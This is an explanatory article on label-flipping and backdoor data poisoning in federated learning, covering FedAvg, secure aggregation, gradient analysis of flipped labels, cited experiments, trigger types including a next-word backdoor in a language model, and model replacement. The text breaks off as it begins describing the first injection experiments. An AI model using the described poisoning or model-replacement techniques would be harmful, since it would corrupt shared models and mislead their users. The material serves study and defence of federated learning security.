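# Label flipping and backdoor data poisoning in federated learning, and why their effects can persist

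## How federated learning works and what a malicious participant can change

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners. A central server sends the current model to the participants, each participant trains it further on its own data, and the server combines the results into a new shared model. In the standard form, training examples never leave the phone, hospital or laboratory that holds them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the technique in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes the production systems that Google, Apple and Meta have since built around it. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, learns next-word prediction this way. The technique is also of interest in medicine because, as Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven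 quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, there may be many patients in total, but their records are spread across many health systems that cannot easily pool them.

Only the owner of the training data can see it, so no one else can check whether it is accurate. In label flipping, a dishonest participant changes the labels on its examples but leaves the images or sentences as they are. In a backdoor attack, it trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the input. Both attacks use false examples to alter the shared model, and how long the change lasts after the attacker leaves depends on how the model is trained.

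### One round of federated averaging

A model's parameters, written *w*, are a long list of numbers. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. The usual method, gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and moves the parameters a short step that way.

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, is the standard way to spread this work over many participants, known as clients. It runs in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server picks a random set $S_t$ of the available clients and sends each of them the global model $w_t$. Client *k* then makes *E* passes, or local epochs, over its own $n_k$ examples, taking one gradient step per batch. With 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 epochs, that comes to 240 steps. The client finishes with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$. Its update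 is the difference between that version and the model it received:

$$\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$$

The server adds a weighted average of the updates to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here *n* is the total number of examples held by the selected clients, so the weights add up to one, and a client with three times as much data gets three times the weight. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule equivalently as an average of the clients' finished models. The form with updates is closer to the one in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). It is more useful for thinking about attacks because it shows that the new model contains the whole of the old one, so whatever a past round left in $w_t$ is still there when the next round begins.

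Clients take hundreds of steps before they report back because phones have slow connections, and more work per round means fewer rounds. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a method that averages after every step. Averaging separately trained networks can produce a bad model, as it did when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters. When both networks started from the same parameters and trained on different data, the average had a clearly lower loss over the whole training set than either network alone. FedAvg also starts clients from the same parameters, since it sends every selected client the same model at the start of each round.

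### Many phones or a few institutions

The simplest assumption about the clients' data is that it comes from one large dataset split among them at random. Each client's examples then come from the same distribution, and a client's average loss equals, in expectation, the loss over all clients' data. Researchers call such data IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients' data is mostly non-IID. One person's typing doesn't represent everyone's, for example, so the loss on a single phone can be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the overall loss.

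Experiments have to imitate this because most standard datasets were not made for federated learning. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, review ways to split them, from sorting handwriting by writer to giving each client only two of the ten digits. The choice of split affects how attack studies should be interpreted. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, distributed images at random among 50 clients, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave each of 100 clients an uneven mix of classes. With uneven data, updates from honest clients already point in different directions, so an unusual update is weak evidence of bad intent. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, list non-IID data among the conditions that make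 poisoning easier.

The number of clients and how often they return also vary. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-device" training, on phones and similar hardware, from "cross-silo" training among organisations. A typical cross-device task draws 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of at least a million, and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. Any one device may take part once or never.

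*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese language model for Google's Gboard that trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round. Of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point, about 8.5 million contributed, each taking part a little over twice on average. For an English model, a single device could have taken part in at most 8 of the first 5,000 rounds, at least 561 rounds apart.

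In cross-silo projects, the clients are institutions, and there are usually fewer than a hundred of them, according to Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. Some projects have only a handful, such as the one described in *From Pilots to Production* (2026), in which three US national security laboratories trained a language model together. Most institutional clients take part in every round. Avent and colleagues conclude that an attacker with one client, who may be insignificant among phones, could have an enormous impact among institutions.

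### What the server receives

In ordinary FedAvg, the server receives updates but no examples, though an update can still reveal a lot about the examples behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. Training changes that parameter only if the word occurs in the user's text, so the non-zero entries of the update show which words the user has recently typed.

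Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, which needs only their sum. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the values 3, 5 and 2 and do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share 25, and the second and third share 70. The first sends 3 + 40 + 25 = 68. The second sends 5 − 40 + 70 = 35. The third sends 2 − 25 − 70 = −93, which is 7 modulo 100. The server adds 68, 35 and 7 to get 110, which is 10 modulo 100, the true total. The three numbers it received look random. The full protocol does this for every entry of the update and can still recover the sum when up to a third of the clients drop out partway.

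This protects honest and dishonest users equally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that a server using secure aggregation cannot detect an anomalous update or trace it to its sender. Secure aggregation is optional, and a server without it can compare updates with one another but still has no examples to check them against.

In Google's newer system, described by Daly, Xiao and colleagues, phones upload encrypted training data instead of model updates, and training takes place inside protected server hardware whose operator cannot read that data. Daly, Xiao and colleagues focus on privacy and do not test poisoning. Because phones no longer send updates, a malicious participant cannot tamper with them, but can still upload false data that the operator cannot inspect.

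### What the attacker controls

Data poisoning is the narrower kind of attack. The client runs the prescribed training program, but on falsified examples. Tolpegin and colleagues assume that a malicious client can alter only its own dataset, not the training algorithm, the loss function, or anything on the server. Such an attack takes little expertise because it requires no knowledge of the model and no tampering with the software.

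In model poisoning, the attacker controls not only the local data but also the local training and the update sent to the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues allow their attacker to choose the training procedure and its settings, alter the trained parameters before sending them, and change tactics from round to round. In both data poisoning and model poisoning, the attacker cannot control the server's averaging rule or the honest clients' training.

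Falsified data always reach the server as an altered update, so every data-poisoning attack is a special case of model poisoning. It is less clear whether false data can reproduce everything that direct tampering with updates can. Avent and colleagues conjectured that tampering is provably stronger but knew of no formal result. Experiments also suggest that it is stronger. In the image tests of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who could tamper with updates did as well with 1% of the clients as a data-poisoning attacker did with 20%. In practice, however, data poisoning may involve more clients, since many more people can feed false data to a phone than can rewrite its learning software.

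Attackers also differ in their goals. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model worse at everything or to stop training from converging. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the model's behavior on particular inputs and leave the rest alone, which makes the attack harder to notice. For example, on a test set with ten equally common classes, a model that got one class entirely wrong and everything else right would still score 90%. Label flipping from one class to another is targeted, and so is a backdoor. The distinction isn't always clear, because an attack on a feature that appears in every test input is untargeted in effect, even if the attacker meant it to be targeted.

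### A tenth of one client's change

Suppose the server selects ten clients with equal weights, one of them malicious. Follow a single parameter that stands at 0, where the honest clients' data would keep it. The nine honest clients leave it alone, and the malicious client's false data move its own copy to 1. The server computes

$$0 + \tfrac{1}{10}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{9}{10}\cdot 0 = 0.1$$

so the client's change enters the global model at a tenth of its size. With 6,500 equally weighted phones it would enter at about 0.00015. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw this dilution at work: when one client merely trained on poisoned data and took part in a single round, it failed to install a backdoor. An attacker who can tamper with the update can enlarge it to make up for the averaging, which is a large part of why model poisoning is stronger, and why some servers cap the size of the updates they accept.

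In the next round the server does not select the malicious client, but averaging alone does not shrink the change any further. The server sends all ten clients the value 0.1, and if none of them alters it, the average is still 0.1. Only honest training that moves the parameter back can remove the change, and the speed depends on how far it moves the parameter each round. If local training halves the change each round, about 0.003 is left after five rounds. If it removes 2% a round, half the change is still there after 34 rounds. If the honest clients' data never affect the parameter, it stays at 0.1 for as long as training runs. This can happen in the keyboard model above, where users who never type a word provide no correction to that word's own parameter.

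The parameter moves further if the malicious client returns every round and pushes its copy to 1 each time. If the honest clients don't pull the parameter back, it reaches 0.65 after ten rounds and keeps approaching 1. If they halve the displacement each round, it levels off near 0.18. This example describes an institution that takes part in every round, rather than a phone that appears eight times in 5,000 rounds.

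A real network has millions of parameters, and its outputs do not change in proportion to them. A tenth of the parameter change can cause many wrong answers or none, so calculating the size of the change is little help in predicting how the model will behave.

### Training after release

Users do not normally use a model while it is still training. Avent and colleagues describe a separate launch process, in which engineers pick a good candidate, test it and roll it out in stages. An attack can therefore harm users only if its effect lasts until engineers pick the candidate. At the pace of the Japanese Gboard model, roughly 79 rounds a day, an effect that lasts 20 rounds is gone in about six hours, while one that lasts 2,000 rounds persists for more than three weeks and is more likely to be present in a release.

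Developers continue training after a model's release because language use changes and they want better models. According to Google Research's *Synthetic and federated*, the company has launched dozens of newly trained Gboard language models to replace older ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe federated models as under continuous update throughout their deployment, which would give an attacker new chances to take part for as long as the model is in use. Practice probably varies. If training continues from the old parameters, the model starts with whatever effects of an earlier attack the honest rounds have failed to remove, whereas a replacement trained from fresh parameters starts with none of them.

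## Label flipping: false labels on unchanged inputs

Tolpegin and colleagues define label flipping by a source class and a target class. Each malicious client relabels every source-class example in its own data as the target class. If the source is airplane and the target is bird, the client labels all its airplane pictures "bird" and leaves its other labels unchanged. The attacker wants the finished model to mistake airplanes for birds. *GShield* (2025) gives much the same definition and adds that the attacker also wants the model to work about as well as before on everything else.

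Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the practical example of a large organisation that trains a spam filter on its members' email. A member who wants to weaken the filter may have no access to the software, but can still mark spam as legitimate.

### Variants and similar attacks

Some papers also use "label flipping" for rules that relabel every class. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), class *c* out of *C* becomes class *C* − *c* − 1, so with ten classes numbered from 0, class 0 becomes 9 and class 3 becomes 6. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) moves every label up by one and turns the last class into the first. With ten classes, either rule makes every label on the client false, so the attack is untargeted in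 effect, although the first paper calls it targeted. Results for these rules are not directly comparable with results for flipping a single pair of classes.

If 100 airplane pictures get false labels in a ten-class task, random flips put about 11 of them in each of the nine other classes, and their effects partly cancel. A source-to-target flip puts all 100 in one class. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) tests both kinds. In one experiment, 30% of clients have half or four-fifths of their labels replaced by a random other class. In another, 20% of clients relabel class 1 as class 0.

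Honest clients also make labelling mistakes. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes clients that get their labels from web keywords, an imperfect model or cheap, unskilled annotators. Such mistakes can consistently replace one label with another, as an attack does. One of its test datasets has a million clothing pictures from shopping sites, with labels taken from the surrounding text. A shop that labelled all its coats "shirt" would produce the same false examples as an attacker who flipped coat to shirt, and they would do the same damage.

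Sign flipping has a similar name but is a form of model poisoning. The client computes an honest update, then reverses its sign before sending it. This requires control of the training software and involves no false labels.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes label flipping from clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the input slightly and keeps a label that looks right to a person. With label flipping, anyone who looked at the picture and label together would see the error, but in federated learning only the client can look at them. The survey also describes work from 2011, before federated learning existed, in which Biggio and colleagues flipped labels to mislead support vector machines, an older type of classifier.

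### What one false label does to the gradient

The last layer of a classifier produces one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the scores $o_1, o_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class *c*:

$$L = -\log p_c = -o_c + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$$

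To see how training changes score *i*, differentiate the loss with respect to it. The first term contributes −1 if *i* is the labelled class and 0 otherwise, and the second contributes $p_i$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where *y* is the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 everywhere else. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, use this formula to explain how the attack works.

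Take an airplane picture to which the model gives probabilities of 0.7 for airplane, 0.2 for bird and 0.1 for everything else.

| | Airplane | Bird | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient with the true label | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient with the label "bird" | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so a negative entry raises the score. Training on the true label raises the airplane score a little and lowers the other two, while training on the false label lowers the airplane score sharply and raises the bird score by even more.

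The false label produces a larger gradient because the gradient grows with the distance between the prediction and the label, and a model that mostly predicts the true class is far from the false label. Here the false label's gradient is nearly three times as long as the true label's (1.07 against 0.37). The gap widens as the model improves. At probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the true label gives a gradient of length 0.02 and the false one a gradient of length 1.39, more than fifty times as long.

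Suppose the attack starts to work, and the model now gives the picture 0.4 for airplane and 0.5 for bird. The true label produces (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1) and the false one (0.4, −0.5, 0.1), so an honest client's airplane picture now changes the model more than a malicious client's. The outcome therefore depends on the share of all airplane pictures that have the false label.

The entry for "other" is 0.1 with either label. Subtracting the true-label gradient from the false-label gradient gives (1, −1, 0), whatever the model's probabilities are. A flip therefore always adds one unit of push away from the source class and one unit towards the target, and nothing for any other class. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) has a similar result outside federated learning, for language models trained on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. In the simplified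 (log-linear) version the paper analyses, reversing a mark changes the gradient by a vector that does not depend on the model's current parameters.

Reversing the sign of the honest gradient would instead give (0.3, −0.2, −0.1). This also lowers the airplane score, but it raises both of the other scores, and the reversed gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident.

Each entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1, which limits how hard a false label can push the scores, whereas a client that tampers with its update can send numbers of any size. Peng and colleagues base their analysis on this difference. They assume that a client with false labels still has a gradient within a fixed distance of the honest average, prove this for a classifier that consists only of a softmax layer, and observe it in experiments with neural networks. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks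 While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) concludes that an omniscient attacker can still cause damage by flipping labels that researchers had thought required false gradients. That attacker knows far more than an ordinary client, which sees only its own data and the global model.

### Which parameters move

Each output has its own weights in the last layer. If we ignore details of the activation function, the gradient for these weights is the error $p_i - y_i$ multiplied by the signals from the layer below. A flipped label therefore directly changes only the source and target outputs' gradients in the last layer. Earlier layers receive a mixture of the errors from all the outputs, so their gradients change too, but the effect of the flip is harder to pick out there because many classes share the same features.

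Jebreel and colleagues trained one client's model twice, first with correct labels and then with its cats relabelled as dogs. The network had about 11 million parameters. Across all of them, the two updates were almost equally long and their directions differed by only 0.41 degrees. For the weights of the cat and dog outputs alone, the angle was 115 degrees, so the updates partly opposed each other, and the poisoned one was nearly three times as long. For the weights of the other outputs, the angle was 18 degrees.

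Jebreel and colleagues also found that the gradients for the source and target outputs stayed larger than those for the other outputs throughout training. Honest and malicious clients give the same labels to examples of every class except the source, so errors on the other outputs shrink as the model improves. On the source and target outputs, the two groups' updates keep opposing each other.

### The founding experiments

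Tolpegin and colleagues carried out the founding study of label flipping in federated learning. They used two standard ten-class image datasets, CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of animals and vehicles) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). In each of 200 rounds, 5 of the 50 clients made one training pass over their data. Each CIFAR-10 client held 1,000 pictures, about 100 per class, so a malicious client falsified about a tenth of its data. The number of malicious clients ranged from 1 to 25 (2% to 50%). They repeated each experiment ten times, choosing the malicious clients at random, and averaged the results.

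They measured source-class recall, the share of the source class's test images that the model gets right. For each dataset, they picked one pair of classes that an unpoisoned model often confused, one that it rarely confused and one in between. The second column below gives the number of source images, out of 1,000, that the unpoisoned model assigned to the target class. The columns after it give the recall lost, in percentage points.

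| Source → target | Already confused | 10% malicious | 30% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 16 | 10.2 | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | 6.0 | 36.3 | 54.7 |
| Dog → cat | 200 | 7.9 | 49.5 | 69.2 |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | 2.3 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | about 20 | 28.7 | 58.9 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 43.4 |

A single malicious client made almost no difference. Recall did not change for dogs, fell 0.6 points for coats and rose one point for shirts. With two, recall fell 3.2 points for dogs and 7.2 for coats. With twenty, the model recognised no dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Losing a whole class that started at 69% recall should lower overall accuracy by about 6.9 points. The actual fall was smaller, presumably because the model recognised more of the real cats.

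A separate comparison of effects across classes supports that explanation. In the three CIFAR-10 attacks, the source class lost a little over 6 points of recall and the target class gained between 1.6 and 3. A model that predicts "bird" more often correctly labels more of the real birds, and the airplanes it mislabels as birds don't lower its recall for birds. The changes in the other eight classes added up to at most 0.34 points, and on Fashion-MNIST to at most 0.2. We would expect this pattern from the gradient (1, −1, 0), and it held even though the flips also affected layers that all ten classes share.

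Malicious clients could take part in any round, including the last, so all these figures describe an attack that is still under way.

### Are similar classes easier to attack?

Tolpegin and colleagues found that label flipping did not consistently do the most damage to classes the model already confused. On CIFAR-10, airplane and bird, which the model rarely confused, suffered the largest loss in four of the six settings they compared. Dog and cat, which it confused often, suffered the largest loss in the other two. On Fashion-MNIST, the most vulnerable pair overall was coat and shirt, which had an intermediate rate of confusion among the pairs tested.

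The evidence is weaker than it looks because each pair had a different source class, so the comparison mixes how similar two classes are with how well the model recognised the source class before the attack. With 40% or more of the clients malicious, the model recognised no dogs at all, so recall for dogs could not fall any further, while recall for airplanes had started higher and had more room to fall. A better test would keep the source class fixed and change only the target.

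*A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a later study based on the opposite expectation, that flips succeed more easily between classes whose examples lie close together in the model's internal features. Both could be right, because Tolpegin and colleagues counted the test images that ended up on the wrong side of the boundary, which is a different measure from closeness in those features.

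### How far the results carry over

The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* cites the counterargument that averaging can dilute the mislabelled data until flipping has little effect. The runs with one malicious client in 50 fit that view. How realistic a percentage of malicious clients is also depends on the total number of clients. In the 50-client experiments, 4% meant two clients, but among a million phones it would mean 40,000. The larger percentages are more realistic for a handful of institutions, where one dishonest member of three is 33%.

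Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, tested that case with a network intrusion detector. One of three clients swapped the labels "attack" and "harmless" on a random 20%, 40% or 60% of its examples. The shared model's accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points, while the accuracy of the malicious client's own model fell from 99.96% to 84.33% at the highest rate. However, the result is weak evidence about FedAvg, because each client trained 100 decision trees and the server pooled them, so the 200 trees from honest clients could always outvote the 100 poisoned ones. Muallem and colleagues expect parameter averaging to do worse but have not yet tested it.

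*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) used FedAvg with ten clients to adapt only the last layer of a trained sketch classifier. Malicious clients relabelled circles as donuts. The attack success rate was the share of test circles that the model called donuts. Circles mistaken for any other class lower recall but don't count towards this rate. Without an attack, the rate was 0.6%, or 3 circles in 500. When all ten clients were malicious, it reached 97.8%, and overall accuracy fell by 9.70 points. Misclassifying 97.8% of one class in ten would by itself lower accuracy by 9.78 points, so the attack did almost no net harm to the other nine classes. Between these extremes, the share of all circle drawings with false labels mattered more than the number of malicious clients.

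### Image generators

Flipped labels can also affect models that generate images. In a conditional generative adversarial network, a generator produces an image for a requested label, and a discriminator network learns to tell real images with that label from generated ones. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, trained such networks with FedAvg across 50 clients. In one task, malicious clients relabelled handwritten 3s as 2s, so that a request for a 2 would tend to produce an image more like a 3.

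Their theory treats the poisoned class as a mixture. If $P_t$ is the true distribution of target-class images and $P_s$ that of source-class images, the generator learns

$$\tilde P_t = (1-\beta)P_t + \beta P_s$$

where β is the share of false examples among all those labelled as the target. With equally common classes and a fraction α of malicious clients, plain flipping gives β = α/(1 + α). Five malicious clients out of 50 make β about 0.09. Even if all 50 are malicious it is only 0.5, because they still hold genuine 2s.

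Shah and Ghosh then ask how far the mixture moves, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For small β they find

$$KL(P_s\,\|\,\tilde P_t) \approx KL(P_s\,\|\,P_t) - \beta D \qquad KL(P_t\,\|\,\tilde P_t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 D$$

where *D* depends only on how different the two classes are. At β = 0.1 the generated 2s have moved towards 3s by 0.1*D*, but their divergence from real 2s is only 0.005*D*. In theory, then, the images take on features of the wrong class well before they look unlike the right one.

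The measurements match the theory only loosely. With plain flipping of handwritten characters, the divergence from the source class was 221 without an attack and 223 with either five or ten malicious clients, so the predicted movement did not appear. The divergence fell to 193 with fifteen malicious clients and to 142 with all fifty. The divergence from the true target jumped from 0.4 to 40 with only five malicious clients, where the theory predicts a very small change. Part of that jump may be the difference between any two separately trained generators, which a second run without an attack would measure.

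The results for image quality are clearer. The standard score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares features of generated and real images, and lower is better. Shah and Ghosh report it for a stronger version of the attack, in which each relabelled example counted five times in training. With five malicious clients, the overall score on handwritten characters barely changed, from 28.4 to 28.6, while the score for the 2s alone worsened from 31.7 to 47.2. With all fifty clients malicious, the overall score was 30.1 and the score for the 2s was 89.4. The overall score changed little because it covers 62 kinds of character, and only one of them changed much.

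Shah and Ghosh doubt that separate checks would help a developer who does not know which classes are under attack, because there are 3,782 possible source–target pairs and each measurement is noisy. But the score that worsened so sharply requires only the target class, so a developer with enough real examples of each character would need to compute only 62 scores, one per character.

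## Backdoor poisoning: tying a trigger to a target class

Label flipping makes the trained model misclassify ordinary airplanes, so a test on correctly labelled airplanes exposes the damage. A backdoor attacker wants the model to give a chosen output when the input contains a trigger and to behave normally otherwise, so that a test set without the trigger shows nothing unusual. *FedGraph* (2026) uses the same definition for language models and describes backdoors in jointly fine-tuned language models as underexplored.

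Some papers use "backdoor" more loosely. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) treats it as a common name for any targeted attack, which would also cover relabelling every airplane as a bird.

### The two-part objective

Suppose the attacker wants the model to call any car with a certain trigger a bird. Write τ for the trigger, *x* ⊕ τ for the picture *x* with the trigger in it, and *y\** for the target class, bird. The malicious client trains its copy of the model to reduce

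$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, \text{clean}} \ell\big(f_w(x),\, y\big) \;+ \sum_{x\,\in\, \text{triggered}} \ell\big(f_w(x\oplus\tau),\, y^*\big)$$

where $f_w(x)$ is the model's prediction and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The first sum is the loss that an honest client would minimise on the same clean data. The second falls as the model assigns triggered pictures to the target class. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, write the same objective in terms of probabilities to maximise, and use cross-entropy in practice.

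Both sums have the same form, so once the client adds triggered pictures labelled "bird" to its dataset, the prescribed training program minimises the combined loss.

### How the trigger becomes evidence

A model with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, can illustrate the effect of training on the mixture. The model classifies each image as a car or a bird. Its bird score minus its car score is *a* for a plain car and *a* + *b* for a car with the trigger, so *a* represents the contribution of the car itself and *b* that of the trigger. The probability of "bird" is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where *s* is the difference in scores.

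The client trains on two copies of one picture, a plain copy labelled "car" and a triggered copy labelled "bird". Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, use such pairs in their attack. Since the gradient for a score is the probability minus the label,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \sigma(a) + \sigma(a+b) - 1 \qquad\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sigma(a+b) - 1$$

If training starts from an honest model with *a* = −2 and *b* = 0, the model initially gives both copies a 0.12 probability of being a bird. The gradients for *a* and *b* are −0.76 and −0.88, so the first step raises both numbers. Raising *a* increases the error on the plain car, and as that error grows, training on the plain copy lowers *a* again. The plain copy has no effect on *b* because it doesn't contain the trigger, so training on the triggered copy keeps raising *b*. By the time *a* = −4 and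 *b* = 8, the model gives the plain car a 0.02 probability of being a bird and the triggered car 0.98.

Without the plain copy, the two gradients are equal and the two numbers rise together. From the same start, adding 3 to each gives the triggered car a 0.98 probability of being a bird, but it also raises the plain car's probability to 0.73, so the model classifies both as birds. Real networks can fail in the same way. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained on a pixel trigger with too little correctly labelled data, the model classified most inputs as birds. Xie and colleagues poisoned every example in the attackers' batches and got a digit classifier that predicted the target class for any input.

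Xie and colleagues also looked at how much a model relies on the trigger. They used a decision tree, which is easier to interpret than a neural network, to rank the 91 input features of a loan-status dataset by importance. Six features scored between 1 and 8 out of 100 in the clean model, and between 28 and 82 after they were used as the trigger.

A trigger may also have an initial advantage if it already resembles the target class. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (*Color Matters*, 2026) varied only the trigger's colour in attacks on a hair-colour classifier. Two of the ten clients trained on faces with a black or white mask or sunglasses added. White triggers worked better when the target was blond hair, and black triggers worked better when it was black hair, by 3.6 to 8.6 percentage points. In the two-number model, this would mean that *b* starts a little above zero. The evidence is only suggestive,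 because the results for the black mask with blond as the target had a standard deviation of 11 points.

### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a pixel pattern, such as a few bright bars in the corner of an image. It can go on any image, but someone has to add it to each one.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues focused on semantic backdoors, which are triggered by a feature the input already has. In CIFAR-10, they used three features of car pictures as triggers: green paint (30 pictures), racing stripes (21) and a striped wall in the background (12). In a next-word predictor, the trigger was the start of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and the chosen output was "delicious". The attacker can pick a feature that occurs naturally, so that other people set off the backdoor without knowing it, or one that only the attacker has, such as an unusual pair of glasses.

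Physical objects can also be triggers. For *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath and colleagues used an image-editing model to put sunglasses on faces and a small blue cap above stop signs. Anyone could add the same objects to a real face or sign. Triggers also exist outside images and text. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) describes a threat detector that takes position as one of its inputs, and the trigger is the position (0, 0).

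An edge-case backdoor targets unmodified inputs that a model rarely sees but would normally classify correctly. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. Formally, each input in the attacker's set has a probability of at most *p*, for some small *p* above zero. Wang and colleagues labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10, as trucks, and handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. Such a backdoor would affect few people, but they could all belong to the same group, such as those with a particular style of handwriting.

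Rare inputs suit the attacker because few honest clients hold correctly labelled copies. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving honest clients some of the same inputs with the right labels. The attack weakened in all five of their tasks but remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of the examples.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found something similar in text when they measured how large an update the "delicious" backdoor needed. The update was half as large when the trigger ended in "tastes" as when it ended in "is", which was nearly 800 times as common in their data. Because "is" appears in so many other contexts, overriding what a model has learned about it takes a larger change.

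### How backdoors differ from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker looks for a small change that moves the input across the boundary between two classes. This requires no access to training and doesn't change the model. A backdoor attacker interferes with training to move the boundary itself.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider pixel-pattern backdoors strictly weaker than adversarial examples, because the attacker has to tamper with training as well as with each input. They see more danger in semantic backdoors, which unmodified inputs can trigger. For example, an attacker might want self-driving cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Doing this with adversarial examples would mean visibly altering hundreds of billboards, whereas a semantic backdoor would make every car that runs the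 model misread the unaltered ones.

Wang and colleagues proved a connection between the two. Suppose small perturbations, each no larger than ε, make a network misclassify *m* chosen inputs. They look for new weights *W′* in a single layer that produce the same wrong answers without the perturbations and leave the outputs for all ordinary examples unchanged. This gives a system of linear equations, which has a solution if the examples' activations (the signals they produce at that layer) are linearly independent. The smallest solution satisfies

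$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activations. It is close to zero when two examples look almost the same to the network. The smaller the perturbations that fool a model, then, the less its weights have to change to contain a backdoor. Wang and colleagues conclude that ruling out backdoors is at least as hard as ruling out adversarial examples.

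However, this condition is hard to meet. Linear independence requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. A malicious client would still have to move the global model to those weights, even though its updates are averaged with honest ones.

### What model replacement adds

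Averaging over ten equally weighted clients reduces each client's change to a tenth of its size. In the two-number model, suppose nine honest clients return *a* = −4 and *b* = 0, while the malicious client returns *a* = −4 and *b* = 8, a working backdoor. The average has *b* = 0.8, so the predicted probability that a triggered car is a bird is only 0.04.

If the malicious client returns *b* = 8 in every round and honest training does not change *b*, the average passes 4 in the seventh round, and "bird" becomes the more likely answer. Data poisoning can therefore work if the client participates often enough.

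In model replacement, the malicious client makes up for the averaging in advance. It first trains a backdoored model *X* that also does well on clean data. It then multiplies the difference between *X* and the global model by the inverse of its own weight in the average. With $n_m$ of the round's *n* examples, its weight is $n_m/n$, so the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{n_m}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{n_m}(X - w_t) + \sum_{\text{honest } k}\frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k \;=\; X + \sum_{\text{honest } k}\frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$$

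In the ten-client example, the client reports a change of 80 in *b*, and the server's average is 8. The new global model is the attacker's model, *X*, plus the honest clients' ordinary changes. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, those changes mostly cancel out late in training, so the new model is close to *X*. Early in training they are large and point in similar directions, so they move the model away from *X*.

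### The first injection experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced model replacement in 2018 and compared it with plain data poisoning. Their image task had 100 clients, with ten participating in each round. Their word-prediction task treated about 83,000 Reddit users as clients, with 100 participating in each round.

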